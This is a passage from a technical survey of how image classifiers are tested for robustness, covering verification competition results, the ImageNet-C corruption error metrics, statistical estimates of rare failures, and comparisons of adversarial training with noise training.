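Only the second row has the same norm and budget as one of the attack-based rankings. The leading CIFAR-10 model in that ranking has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, more than twice the 35.49% in the table. The two figures come from different networks, and the gap arises both because a network trained for certificates is less accurate and because a network trained against attacks is very hard to certify.

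Kaulen's results also show how unfinished proofs can distort a comparison between models. At 2/255, a wider version of the network in the table had higher clean accuracy (85.37% against 83.54%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28% against 66.04%). However, the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of images for the wider network and 6.58% for the narrower one. Robust accuracy is therefore between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower one, so either could be more robust.

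### What verifiers could solve in 2026

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. A deliberately simple entry, which ran a PGD attack and then propagated bounds without splitting, solved 1,551.

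Verification has become much faster since *Reluplex*. The competition still includes 186 problems about the aircraft networks, some of which originally took days or never finished. Three tools now solve all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The overall figure of 94% is a poor guide to performance on large image classifiers, because many of the problems concern small networks for tasks such as control or sentence classification. The winner solved 38 of 60 problems drawn from Kaulen's networks, which he chose to include hard cases. When he tried to verify all six of his networks on 10,000 images each, 2,994 attempts reached the 1,000-second limit without a result, and those alone took nearly 35 days of computing.

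The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved all 18 problems about VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, though some of these allowed changes to only a single pixel. It solved 123 of 200 problems about two small vision transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Transformers multiply and rescale their internal values, and these operations are harder to bound than a ReLU.

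A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but a faulty verifier that always answered "robust" could also have scored 200, because the designers of that set had removed almost every image on which an attack succeeds. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problems.

A certificate is therefore only as reliable as the software that produces it. Some problems in the competition contain deliberately hidden errors that ordinary attacks rarely find. On these problems, the organisers penalised one answer from the winner and eight from another leading tool. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds numbers when it runs the network, so an answer very close to the decision boundary can differ between the proof and the running system. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require verifiers to output their proofs, so that a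 separate program can check them.

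## Noise and corruption tests: measuring errors on randomly degraded inputs

Noise and corruption tests measure a model's average error rate when a random process, with no access to the model, degrades its inputs. Attacks and certificates, by contrast, concern the worst perturbation within a budget. A tester simply degrades the images, runs the model and counts the errors. Deciding which degradations to include and how strong to make them is much harder, and most disputes about these tests concern that choice.

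### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the standard test, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 corruptions to the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set.

| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in dim light), shot noise (from the graininess of light itself), impulse noise (from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
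| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five levels, from barely noticeable to severe, so every photograph has 75 degraded versions. Some corruptions also vary at random from image to image. For example, no two photographs have the same fog.

Some corruptions hide the object far more than others, which makes raw error rates hard to average. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E^{f}_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s, the model's corruption error is

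$$\mathrm{CE}^{f}_{c}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage.

Suppose a model misclassifies 40%, 46%, 54%, 64% and 76% of foggy images at the five severities, and AlexNet misclassifies 55%, 62%, 70%, 78% and 85%. (These rates are invented.) The sums are 280 and 350, so the model's corruption error for fog is 280/350, or 80%, meaning it makes four errors for every five of AlexNet's. A model can score above 100, as the small network SqueezeNet did with an mCE of 104.4.

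Because the mCE divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's, removing one percentage point of error improves the score more on corruptions where AlexNet makes few errors than on those where it makes many. The mCE also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions as they occur in the world. The score is meant for comparing models and does not predict how often a particular camera system will fail.

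A model may have a low mCE just because it makes fewer errors on all images, including clean ones. To correct for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. In the fog example, suppose the clean error is 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet. Fog then raises the model's average error by 32 points and AlexNet's by 26, so the relative corruption error is 32/26, or 123%.

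Networks had not improved in several years by this measure. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose from 100 to 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed.

I think the subtraction somewhat over-penalizes accurate models, which have more right answers to lose. In the invented example, the model keeps 44 of its 76 points of clean accuracy in fog, or 58%, while AlexNet keeps 30 of 56, or 54%. The model is slightly more robust than AlexNet by that ratio but clearly less robust by the difference. The choice between ratio and difference matters less for larger networks. ResNeXt-101 had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1, so it made fewer errors than AlexNet and lost less accuracy.

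### ImageNet-P: counting changed answers

A second test from the same paper, ImageNet-P, measures whether answers stay the same under much milder changes. Each sequence has more than 30 frames, all made from one photograph. From one frame to the next, the picture might slide by one pixel, turn slightly or become a little brighter. There are ten kinds of change. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames that receive different answers. A sequence of n frames has n − 1 steps from one frame to the next, so for m sequences it is

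$$\text{flip probability}=\frac{\text{number of steps at which the answer changes}}{m\,(n-1)}$$

If a model labels five successive frames toucan, toucan, pelican, toucan, toucan, its answer flips in two of four steps. In the noise sequences, the test compares every frame with the clean first one, because successive frames do not build on one another.

The predictions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed in 15.6% of steps when a photograph was gradually resized. This rate amounts to between four and five changes over 30 steps, even though no adversary chose the inputs.

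Flip probability doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so a classifier that always returns "frog" gets the best possible score, zero. A network can also be more accurate than another on corrupted images but less stable. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared two versions of the VGG-19 network, the one with batch normalisation (a step that rescales a network's internal values) had the better (lower) mCE, 81.6 against 88.9, but its answers were less stable on ImageNet-P.

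### Scores in 2026

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for networks trained on ImageNet. It also includes results on two later test sets, which other researchers made with different corruptions. ImageNet-C̄ (2021) has ten new corruptions, and 3D Common Corruptions (2022) has twelve that imitate real distortions using three-dimensional information about the scene.

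| Network | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C̄ | mCE, 3D Common Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.4% | 86.2 | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 80.7% | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 84.0% | 53.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 |

ConvNeXt-base makes just over half as many errors as AlexNet, and the scores are far enough apart to rank the networks clearly. The ranking is the same on all three sets, which is some evidence that networks have improved in general, not only on the original 15 corruptions.

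ImageNet-C is less useful for comparing models trained on images collected from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision models on a version with 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat". Scores levelled off among the stronger models, so the test no longer separates them well.

### When the training data resemble the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich meant ImageNet-C to test models on corruptions that were new to them. They discouraged training on the 15 test corruptions and supplied four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. However, it is hard to decide which corruptions count as new. Their rules allow training on uniform noise, which is not in the test but is similar to the test's Gaussian noise.

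The later test sets help detect gains that are specific to ImageNet-C. Yang and colleagues propose a method that, early in training, compares a network's first-layer features on clean and corrupted images. It keeps the features that change least and uses flipped or shuffled copies of them to replace the rest. When they combined it with AugMix, a training method that blends several distorted copies of each image, the mCE improved from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but worsened from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C̄. With ConvNeXt-base, the same method improved both scores by about three points.

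Web-scale training makes the problem harder to avoid, because nobody chooses the corruptions in the training data. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms. They easily found photographs with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression artifacts. A model trained on such a collection has probably seen most of the corruption types in ImageNet-C.

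They therefore designed six distortions that seldom occur even on the web:

- **Mosaic** rebuilds the photograph from small pictures of matching colour.
- **Glitched** shifts strips of the image sideways and separates its colours.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping figures.
- **Stickers** pastes patches of other images over it.
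- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.

LAION-C applies six distortions at five severities to 273 photographs in each of 16 classes, giving 131,040 images. LAION-C is about 70 from LAION on a standard measure of distance between image collections, while ImageNet-C is about 40 from LAION, which supports the claim that the new distortions are less familiar. Li and colleagues also cite LAION-C's greater difficulty, but this is weaker evidence because an image can be hard to recognise even when the kind of damage is familiar.

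Among nine models trained on LAION data, scores on LAION-C had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 10 on other common test sets. That may overstate how well LAION-C separates models. Li and colleagues tuned the severity levels to produce scores from near-perfect down to chance, and the comparison includes all of them, so some of the spread may come from differences in severity.

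Whether familiar corruptions are a flaw in a test depends on the test's purpose. A model trained on millions of blurred photographs is robust to blur, which benefits someone installing a camera. But its score on blurred images is poor evidence of how it would handle a kind of corruption absent from its training data. LAION-C provides better evidence of that, but it uses distortions that cameras don't produce, such as mosaics, so its scores are weak evidence of error rates in use.

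### Simulated weather and real weather

Software generates the fog and snow in ImageNet-C, and a model that performs well on simulated fog may not perform well on real fog. Yang and colleagues compare the two directly for segmentation, the task of assigning a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. The score is mean intersection over union, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, with 100 being perfect.

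One training method improved all six segmentation models it was applied to on Cityscapes-C, a set of street scenes with simulated corruptions, by 4.1 points on average. On ACDC, a set of real scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow, the average gain was 0.9 points, and most of that came from one model. Mask2Former gained the most on Cityscapes-C, rising from 40.8 to 47.1, but its ACDC score fell from 47.1 to 46.9.

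ACDC and Cityscapes-C differ in more than whether the damage is real or simulated. ACDC has a large share of night scenes, on which every model did badly, and Cityscapes-C includes noise and compression as well as weather. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the shortfall comes from unrealistic simulation. But it does show that a gain on simulated corruptions can almost vanish on real ones, so a developer who cares about real weather has to test in it.

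### Compression in the released files

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Ford and colleagues found that this compression can greatly change a network's score. They trained an Inception v3 network on noisy ImageNet images and tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise. The network scored 57% when they added the noise in memory, without compression, but only 10% on the released files. People can hardly see the difference between the compressed and uncompressed versions of one noisy photograph, but the network labelled the uncompressed version "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed version "submarine" with 52%.

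Compression also distorted the comparison between models. Averaged over the five severities, training on noise raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% when the test images were corrupted in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the released files. A researcher with only the files would conclude that training on noise barely helps against noise. The network had probably learned to handle noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and compression changes that fine structure. Scores on the in-memory images and the released files are therefore not comparable.

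The benchmark's average can also hide drops in accuracy on individual corruptions. From memory, the same noise-trained network gained 27 points on Gaussian noise, but its accuracy on fog fell from 60.0% to 54.0%.

Noise tests have one advantage over attacks. They use no gradients, so gradient masking cannot disable them. Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs and tested several defences, including random resizing and padding, that had looked strong only because they masked gradients. None improved accuracy on the noisy images. Such a result is a useful warning but doesn't prove that a defence has failed, since Mądry's MNIST network withstands small adversarial changes but is less accurate than an ordinary network on noisy images.

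### Many random draws around one input

ImageNet-C contains one random draw of each corruption at each severity for every photograph. This is enough to compare averages over thousands of photographs, but it shows little about how reliable a model is on any one of them. To measure that, a tester applies many random perturbations to the same input.

With Q again for the distribution of the perturbations and y for the right label, the failure probability at x is

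$$p(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim Q}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big]$$

and the probabilistic robustness is 1 − p(x). If the model fails on k of n independent draws, the estimate of p(x) is

$$\hat p=\frac{k}{n},\qquad \text{with standard error}\quad \sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Twenty failures in 1,000 draws give an estimate of 2%, with a standard error of 0.44 points.

If there are no failures, both the estimate and its standard error are zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. An upper bound is more informative. A model with failure probability p gets through n draws without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is only 5%:

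$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.0\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. A thousand draws without a failure therefore bound the failure probability at about 0.3%, and a million draws at about three in a million. To bound it at one in a billion, a tester would need three billion draws for each image.

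Testing a model on random noise cannot rule out adversarial examples, no matter how many draws are tested. For the earlier linear classifier, an adversary could cause a failure immediately, even though no feasible number of random draws would turn one up.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, average the failure probability over a whole test set. To show why, they describe networks that read medical scans, where equipment in different hospitals adds random noise. One network might withstand every allowed change on 80% of scans but often be fooled by noise on the rest. They would prefer another that is right under 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it withstands the worst case on far fewer scans. If "often" means half the time, the first network is right under only 90%.

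The average failure probability across all images is also easier to estimate than that of one robust image, because a few fragile images usually account for most of the average. Suppose ten images in a thousand each fail on 20% of random perturbations, and the others each fail on one in a billion. The average is 0.2%, and almost all of it comes from those ten, so a tester can measure it well without knowing whether the others fail once in a billion draws or once in a trillion.

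### Estimating very rare failures

Sometimes rare failures are the ones that matter. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network will almost certainly fail on some input, so verifying that a failure exists is of little use to the manufacturer, who needs to know whether failures are rare enough to accept.

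Plain sampling is inefficient here because almost every draw is a success and adds little information. For a relative error of 10%, a tester needs about 100 failures, which takes 100 million draws if the failure probability is one in a million. Webb and colleagues adapted an older technique, multi-level splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Let s be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one, so that the model fails when s reaches zero. The method works as follows:

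1. Draw N perturbations from Q and compute s for each.
2. Set a level that only the highest tenth of the draws reach, or zero if that is lower.
3. Discard the draws below the level, and copy the others at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level. (The full acceptance rule also keeps the copies distributed as Q is above that level.)
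5. Compute s for the moved copies and return to step 2, until the level reaches zero.
6. Multiply together the shares of draws that reached each level.

For example, suppose a tenth of the draws in each set reach the next level, for nine levels, and 40% of the last set reach zero. The failure probability is then 0.1⁹ × 0.4, or four in ten billion. With 1,000 draws and 100 steps per copy, this takes about 900,000 runs of the network. Plain sampling would need 2.5 billion runs, on average, to see one failure.

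If the model never fails, the levels keep rising without reaching zero, so the procedure would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running product falls below a chosen threshold, and report a probability of zero. That zero is a statistical conclusion, not a certificate. The copies find failures by moving towards higher values of s, so they could miss a small region of failures if s does not rise gradually around it. If the method does find failures, it produces inputs that anyone can check.

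### Between the average and the worst case

A failure that occurs once in a billion draws hardly affects an average, but it decides the worst case completely. In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, joined the two measures in one family. For each input, they compute

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\big[L(x+\delta,y)^{\,q}\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

and then average over inputs. Here L is the loss, and the number q sets how much weight high losses receive. Setting q = 1 gives the ordinary average over random perturbations. As q grows without limit, the expression approaches the largest loss that any perturbation in the range of Q can cause.

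Suppose that the loss is 0.1 for 999 perturbations in a thousand and 10 for the remaining one. The measure is 0.11 at q = 1, 0.33 at q = 2, 5.0 at q = 10 and 9.3 at q = 100. (This q has nothing to do with the norm that limits the size of the perturbation.)

For large q, a plain random sample gives too low a value because it rarely includes the worst perturbations. Rice and colleagues instead draw the first perturbation from Q and each later one from a version of Q weighted by the loss raised to a power t. This power rises in equal steps from 0 to q, so later draws increasingly favour high losses. They estimate the measure as the geometric mean of the losses. For an ordinary MNIST network at q = 1,000, plain sampling gave 0.27 and their method gave 4.46. If the sampling worked well, the true value cannot be much lower than 4.46. PGD found an average loss of 11.65.

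On CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 0.03 in each value, they obtained these losses, where lower is better:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| On random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The noise-trained network is best at q = 1 and q = 10, and the adversarially trained one is best from q = 100 upwards. Measuring only the two extremes would not show where the order changes. But the family gives no basis for choosing one q over another, and q has no direct meaning for a user, unlike a failure rate. Even q = 1,000 is far from the worst case for the first two networks. The gap was smaller for rotations, crops and changes of size, which take only a few numbers to describe. For these changes, an ordinary network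 had a loss of 4.889 at q = 1,000, and the largest loss the search found averaged 5.625.

### When nobody knows the noise distribution

All these estimates require a distribution Q, and testers usually choose Gaussian or uniform noise for convenience. Wang, Webb and Rainforth found that robustness carried over well between perturbation distributions, and concluded that testers don't need to know the exact distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, they replace the single distribution with a set of possible ones and report the lowest probabilistic robustness across the set.

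This value can't exceed the probabilistic robustness for any one distribution in the set, and it can't be lower than the worst-case score. If the set includes every distribution, it includes one that always produces the most harmful perturbation, so the value equals the worst-case score. The measure is therefore useful only if there is a reason to limit the set.

To find a harmful distribution, they train a small network to produce random perturbations that make a fixed classifier fail as often as possible. The network generates a coarse random pattern, enlarges it to image size and keeps it within the budget. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget, as shares of the clean images that each classifier gets right.

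| Classifier | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.21% | 95.28% | 76.29% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.94% | 92.42% | 86.84% | 0.00% |

The two standard kinds of noise give similar scores, which fits the earlier finding that the exact distribution matters little. The learned noise harms ResNet-18 much more and reverses the ranking of the two networks. Its coarse patterns probably explain much of the difference. The effects of independent changes to neighbouring pixels mostly cancel, as in the linear example, while a smooth pattern shifts many pixels in the same direction. Lighting changes and smudges on a lens also affect whole regions, so tests with independent pixel noise may overestimate robustness in use.

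Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative, but like an attack, it can understate the harm because a better search might find a more harmful distribution. Their own results contain evidence of this. In one comparison on ResNet-18, accuracy was 76.27% under noise that could depend on both the image and its label, and 64.88% under noise that could depend only on the label. A generator given the image can ignore it, so the lowest possible accuracy under the first kind of noise can't be higher than under the second. The search therefore missed that minimum by at least 11 percentage points.

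### An example from medical imaging

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applied these ideas to PathMNIST, a set of colorectal tissue images in nine classes. It followed the protocol of PRBench, a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, and used six kinds of corruption that can arise from poor focus, movement, staining or ageing equipment.

ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of clean images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation, 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. It was 62.84% and 76.83% for the two directions of brightness change. ResNet-50's probabilistic robustness was higher under defocus (72.32%) but only slightly higher under motion blur (40.74%).

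These figures measure accuracy on images that already have a given kind of damage, so their practical importance depends on how often that damage occurs. If accuracy on motion-blurred images is 40.20%, and one image in a hundred has such blur while the rest are clean, overall accuracy would fall only from 90.68% to about 90.2%. With one blurred image in five, it would fall to about 80.6%. A hospital would need records from its own equipment to know how often such blur occurs.

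## Training experiments: whether protection against one threat helps with the other

Developers can make a model more robust by training it on perturbed inputs. Adversarial training uses perturbations found by an attack, and noise training uses random ones. Since about 2019, researchers have tested whether a model trained against one kind of perturbation also withstands the other, and how much accuracy it loses on unperturbed inputs.

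### The two kinds of training

In ordinary training, a network receives labelled images in small batches, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights θ slightly to reduce the loss. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, adds an attack to every round:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Run PGD against the network's current weights to find, for each image, a perturbation within the budget that makes the loss high.
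3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, keeping the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new perturbations because the weights have changed.

This procedure approximately minimises ρ(θ) from Mądry's formula, which averages over images the maximum loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Noise training replaces that maximum with an average over a distribution Q of random perturbations:

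$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\, L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here one random draw per image is enough in each round, because the network meets the same image many times with fresh noise.

Suppose a network fails on one perturbation in a million around some image. Adversarial training may find that perturbation and train the network on it. Noise training will almost never sample it, and the loss on it hardly affects the average loss. But if the decision boundary is roughly flat, as Ford and colleagues found for most of their networks, either method should help against both threats, since both push the boundary away from the images.

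### Mixed results in 2019 and 2020

Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions like those of ImageNet-C to CIFAR-10 images. They compared an ordinary network, Mądry's adversarially trained network and one trained on Gaussian noise of scale σ up to 0.1. The table gives accuracy averaged over five severities. The overall figure excludes Gaussian noise, which the third network had trained on.

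| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Both methods raised the overall score by almost five points, but both did badly on fog and reduced contrast. Under the most severe loss of contrast, accuracy was 85.7% for the ordinary network, 55.3% for Mądry's adversarially trained network and 19.4% for the noise-trained one. Lower accuracy on clean images explains only a small part of these differences. Mądry's network classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly, so severe contrast loss lowered its accuracy by 32 points, compared with about nine for the ordinary network. The amount of noise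 also matters, since training with noise of up to 0.4 reduced the overall score to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

Training with noise also gave some protection against small adversarial perturbations, though less than adversarial training did. Ford and colleagues concluded that researchers studying adversarial examples and those studying noise were working on essentially the same problem.

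Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. They then tested the networks on ten perturbations: Gaussian noise, blur, interference patterns, obstructions, rotations, shifts, vertical flips, and changes in contrast, brightness and colour. They divided each network's accuracy on perturbed images by its accuracy on clean images, so a score of 1 means no loss of accuracy.

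Laugros and colleagues found that an ordinary network had an average score of 0.85 over ten perturbations, while four adversarially trained networks averaged 0.84 or 0.85. A network trained on all ten perturbations averaged 0.97, but full-access attacks still reduced its accuracy almost to zero. They therefore called robustness to these perturbations and robustness to adversarial attacks independent.

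Although the averages are equal, scores on individual corruptions changed greatly in both directions. For the network trained against PGD, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.95 on Gaussian noise and from 0.78 to 0.94 on blur. It fell from 0.87 to 0.75 on contrast, from 0.94 to 0.87 on brightness and from 0.89 to 0.81 on shifts. These results agree with those of Ford and colleagues far better than the two conclusions suggest.

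Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of corruptions. Laugros and colleagues found that training on one kind of noise also protects against other kinds, and that the same is true of blur, so they kept only one of each. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur. If noise counts three times, blur four times, and contrast and brightness once each, the same PGD-trained network has an average score of 0.91, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary one. Adversarial training can therefore look useful or useless on average, depending on which corruptions are included.

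*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) found a more one-sided relationship on full-sized ImageNet. An adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than an ordinary one on elastic stretching and JPEG compression, and much less accurate on some other corruptions. A ResNet-50 trained on noise did well on ImageNet-C and was slightly more accurate under attack than an ordinary network.

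Rusak and colleagues' noise training beat almost every earlier method on ImageNet-C, whereas Ford and colleagues had seen only modest gains. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained network, added noise to half of each batch and tuned the noise scale carefully. Ford and colleagues had trained a different network from scratch, adding noise of varying scale to every image. The results of such comparisons therefore depend on training details as well as on the source of the perturbations.

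### Fine detail and coarse patterns

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and carry fine detail.

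Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while independent pixel noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies. Noise therefore hides fine detail long before it hides broad shapes, and a network trained on noisy images learns to rely on the shapes. Yin and colleagues found that both noise training and adversarial training improved robustness to high-frequency corruptions but reduced it for low-frequency ones such as fog and contrast loss, which mainly alter the broad areas of light and dark that such a network depends on.

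This explanation fits most of the table above, including the large gains on shot noise and the losses on fog and contrast. It fits some other results less well. Shifting a picture barely changes the strength of any frequency, yet adversarial training made the networks Laugros and colleagues tested more sensitive to shifts. Frequency is probably one important factor among several. The explanation also supports Yin and colleagues' recommendation to train on a more varied set of changes, so that the network can't neglect either frequency range.

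### PRBench: many training methods on the same test

The early papers used different networks, corruptions and scores. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods under one protocol, using 229 trained models, ten network designs and seven image datasets. They measured both accuracy under several attacks and probabilistic robustness, the probability that a model's answer stays correct under random perturbations.

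The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The random perturbations are uniform noise, which changes every colour value independently by up to the stated radius. The last column is the time for one pass through the training images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, radius 0.12 | Seconds per pass |
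|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |

The radius labelled 0.03 is 8/255, the same as in training, while the radius of 0.12 is nearly four times as large as any perturbation used in training. PRBench's attack budget also appears to be 8/255. Its figure of 46.34% is very close to the 46.74% that *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured under AutoAttack for the same kind of network and training, with 8/255 as the default budget.

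Noise training gave no protection against AutoAttack, which is consistent with the modest gains that Ford and colleagues measured. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so noise training can move the nearest errors considerably further away and still leave them within that budget.

Adversarial training, by contrast, gave the highest probabilistic robustness at both radii, even though the networks never trained on random noise. It also gave the highest robustness under Gaussian noise and under Laplace noise, which produces occasional larger changes. *PRBench* concludes that probabilistic robustness generally comes "for free" with adversarial training, and tentatively suggests that separate methods to improve it may rarely be needed in practice.

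### How the denominator changes the ranking

That conclusion depends heavily on which images each measure includes. PRBench measures accuracy under attack over all test images, but probabilistic robustness only over the images that the network classifies correctly without a perturbation. The adversarially trained network's 99.63% probabilistic robustness therefore excludes the 16% of clean images that it misclassifies.

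Multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy gives a score over all test images. It slightly understates accuracy on noisy images, because noise sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. The next table gives this score for uniform test noise and adds a network trained on Gaussian noise.

| Training | Radius 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
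| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

At the training radius, the adversarially trained network now scores lowest, nine points below the ordinary one. The network trained on Gaussian noise beats the adversarially trained network at the first three radii and matches it at the fourth. When the test noise is also Gaussian, the adversarially trained network leads, but only at radii of 0.10 and above.

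ViT-Large, a much larger network, scores higher after ordinary training than after adversarial training at every radius. It is a transformer with 307 million parameters, pretrained on other images before its training on CIFAR-10. By the same calculation, its score at the largest radius is 86.7% after ordinary training and 85.6% after adversarial training, and the gap is larger at smaller radii.

Both scores are legitimate, since the conditional score isolates the harm done by the noise and the overall score is closer to what a user experiences. Someone who expects mild sensor noise and no attacker would do better with noise training, which lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by less than one point and took no longer than ordinary training. Adversarial training is worth its drawbacks if attacks are likely or the noise may be much stronger than expected.

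PRBench also reports the share of correctly classified images whose probabilistic robustness is at least 99%. The share was 89.82% for the ordinary network, 94.90% for the network trained on uniform noise and 98.01% for the adversarially trained one. The test uses only 100 random draws per image, so these figures are less precise than they look. Even when all 100 draws succeed, the 95% confidence upper bound on the image's failure probability is about 3%.

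All the random perturbations in PRBench alter each pixel independently, so the benchmark doesn't measure robustness to fog or contrast changes. Adversarial training helps most with the kind of fine-grained noise PRBench uses, and the results of Ford and colleagues give good reason to doubt that it helps with random changes in general.

### Methods that aim at both

Several methods try to combine the strengths of the two approaches. Rusak and colleagues trained a second, small network to generate the noise. The generator looks for the noise distribution that causes the most errors, while the classifier learns to withstand it:

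$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\, L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here φ stands for the generator's weights and p_φ for the distribution of its noise. The adversary chooses one distribution instead of a separate perturbation for each image, which makes it much weaker than PGD. To stop the classifier from forgetting earlier kinds of noise, they kept old versions of the generator and used them for a fifth of the training images. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C above that of their plain noise training. When they allowed the noise in neighbouring pixels to be correlated, accuracy on images corrupted with snow also improved.

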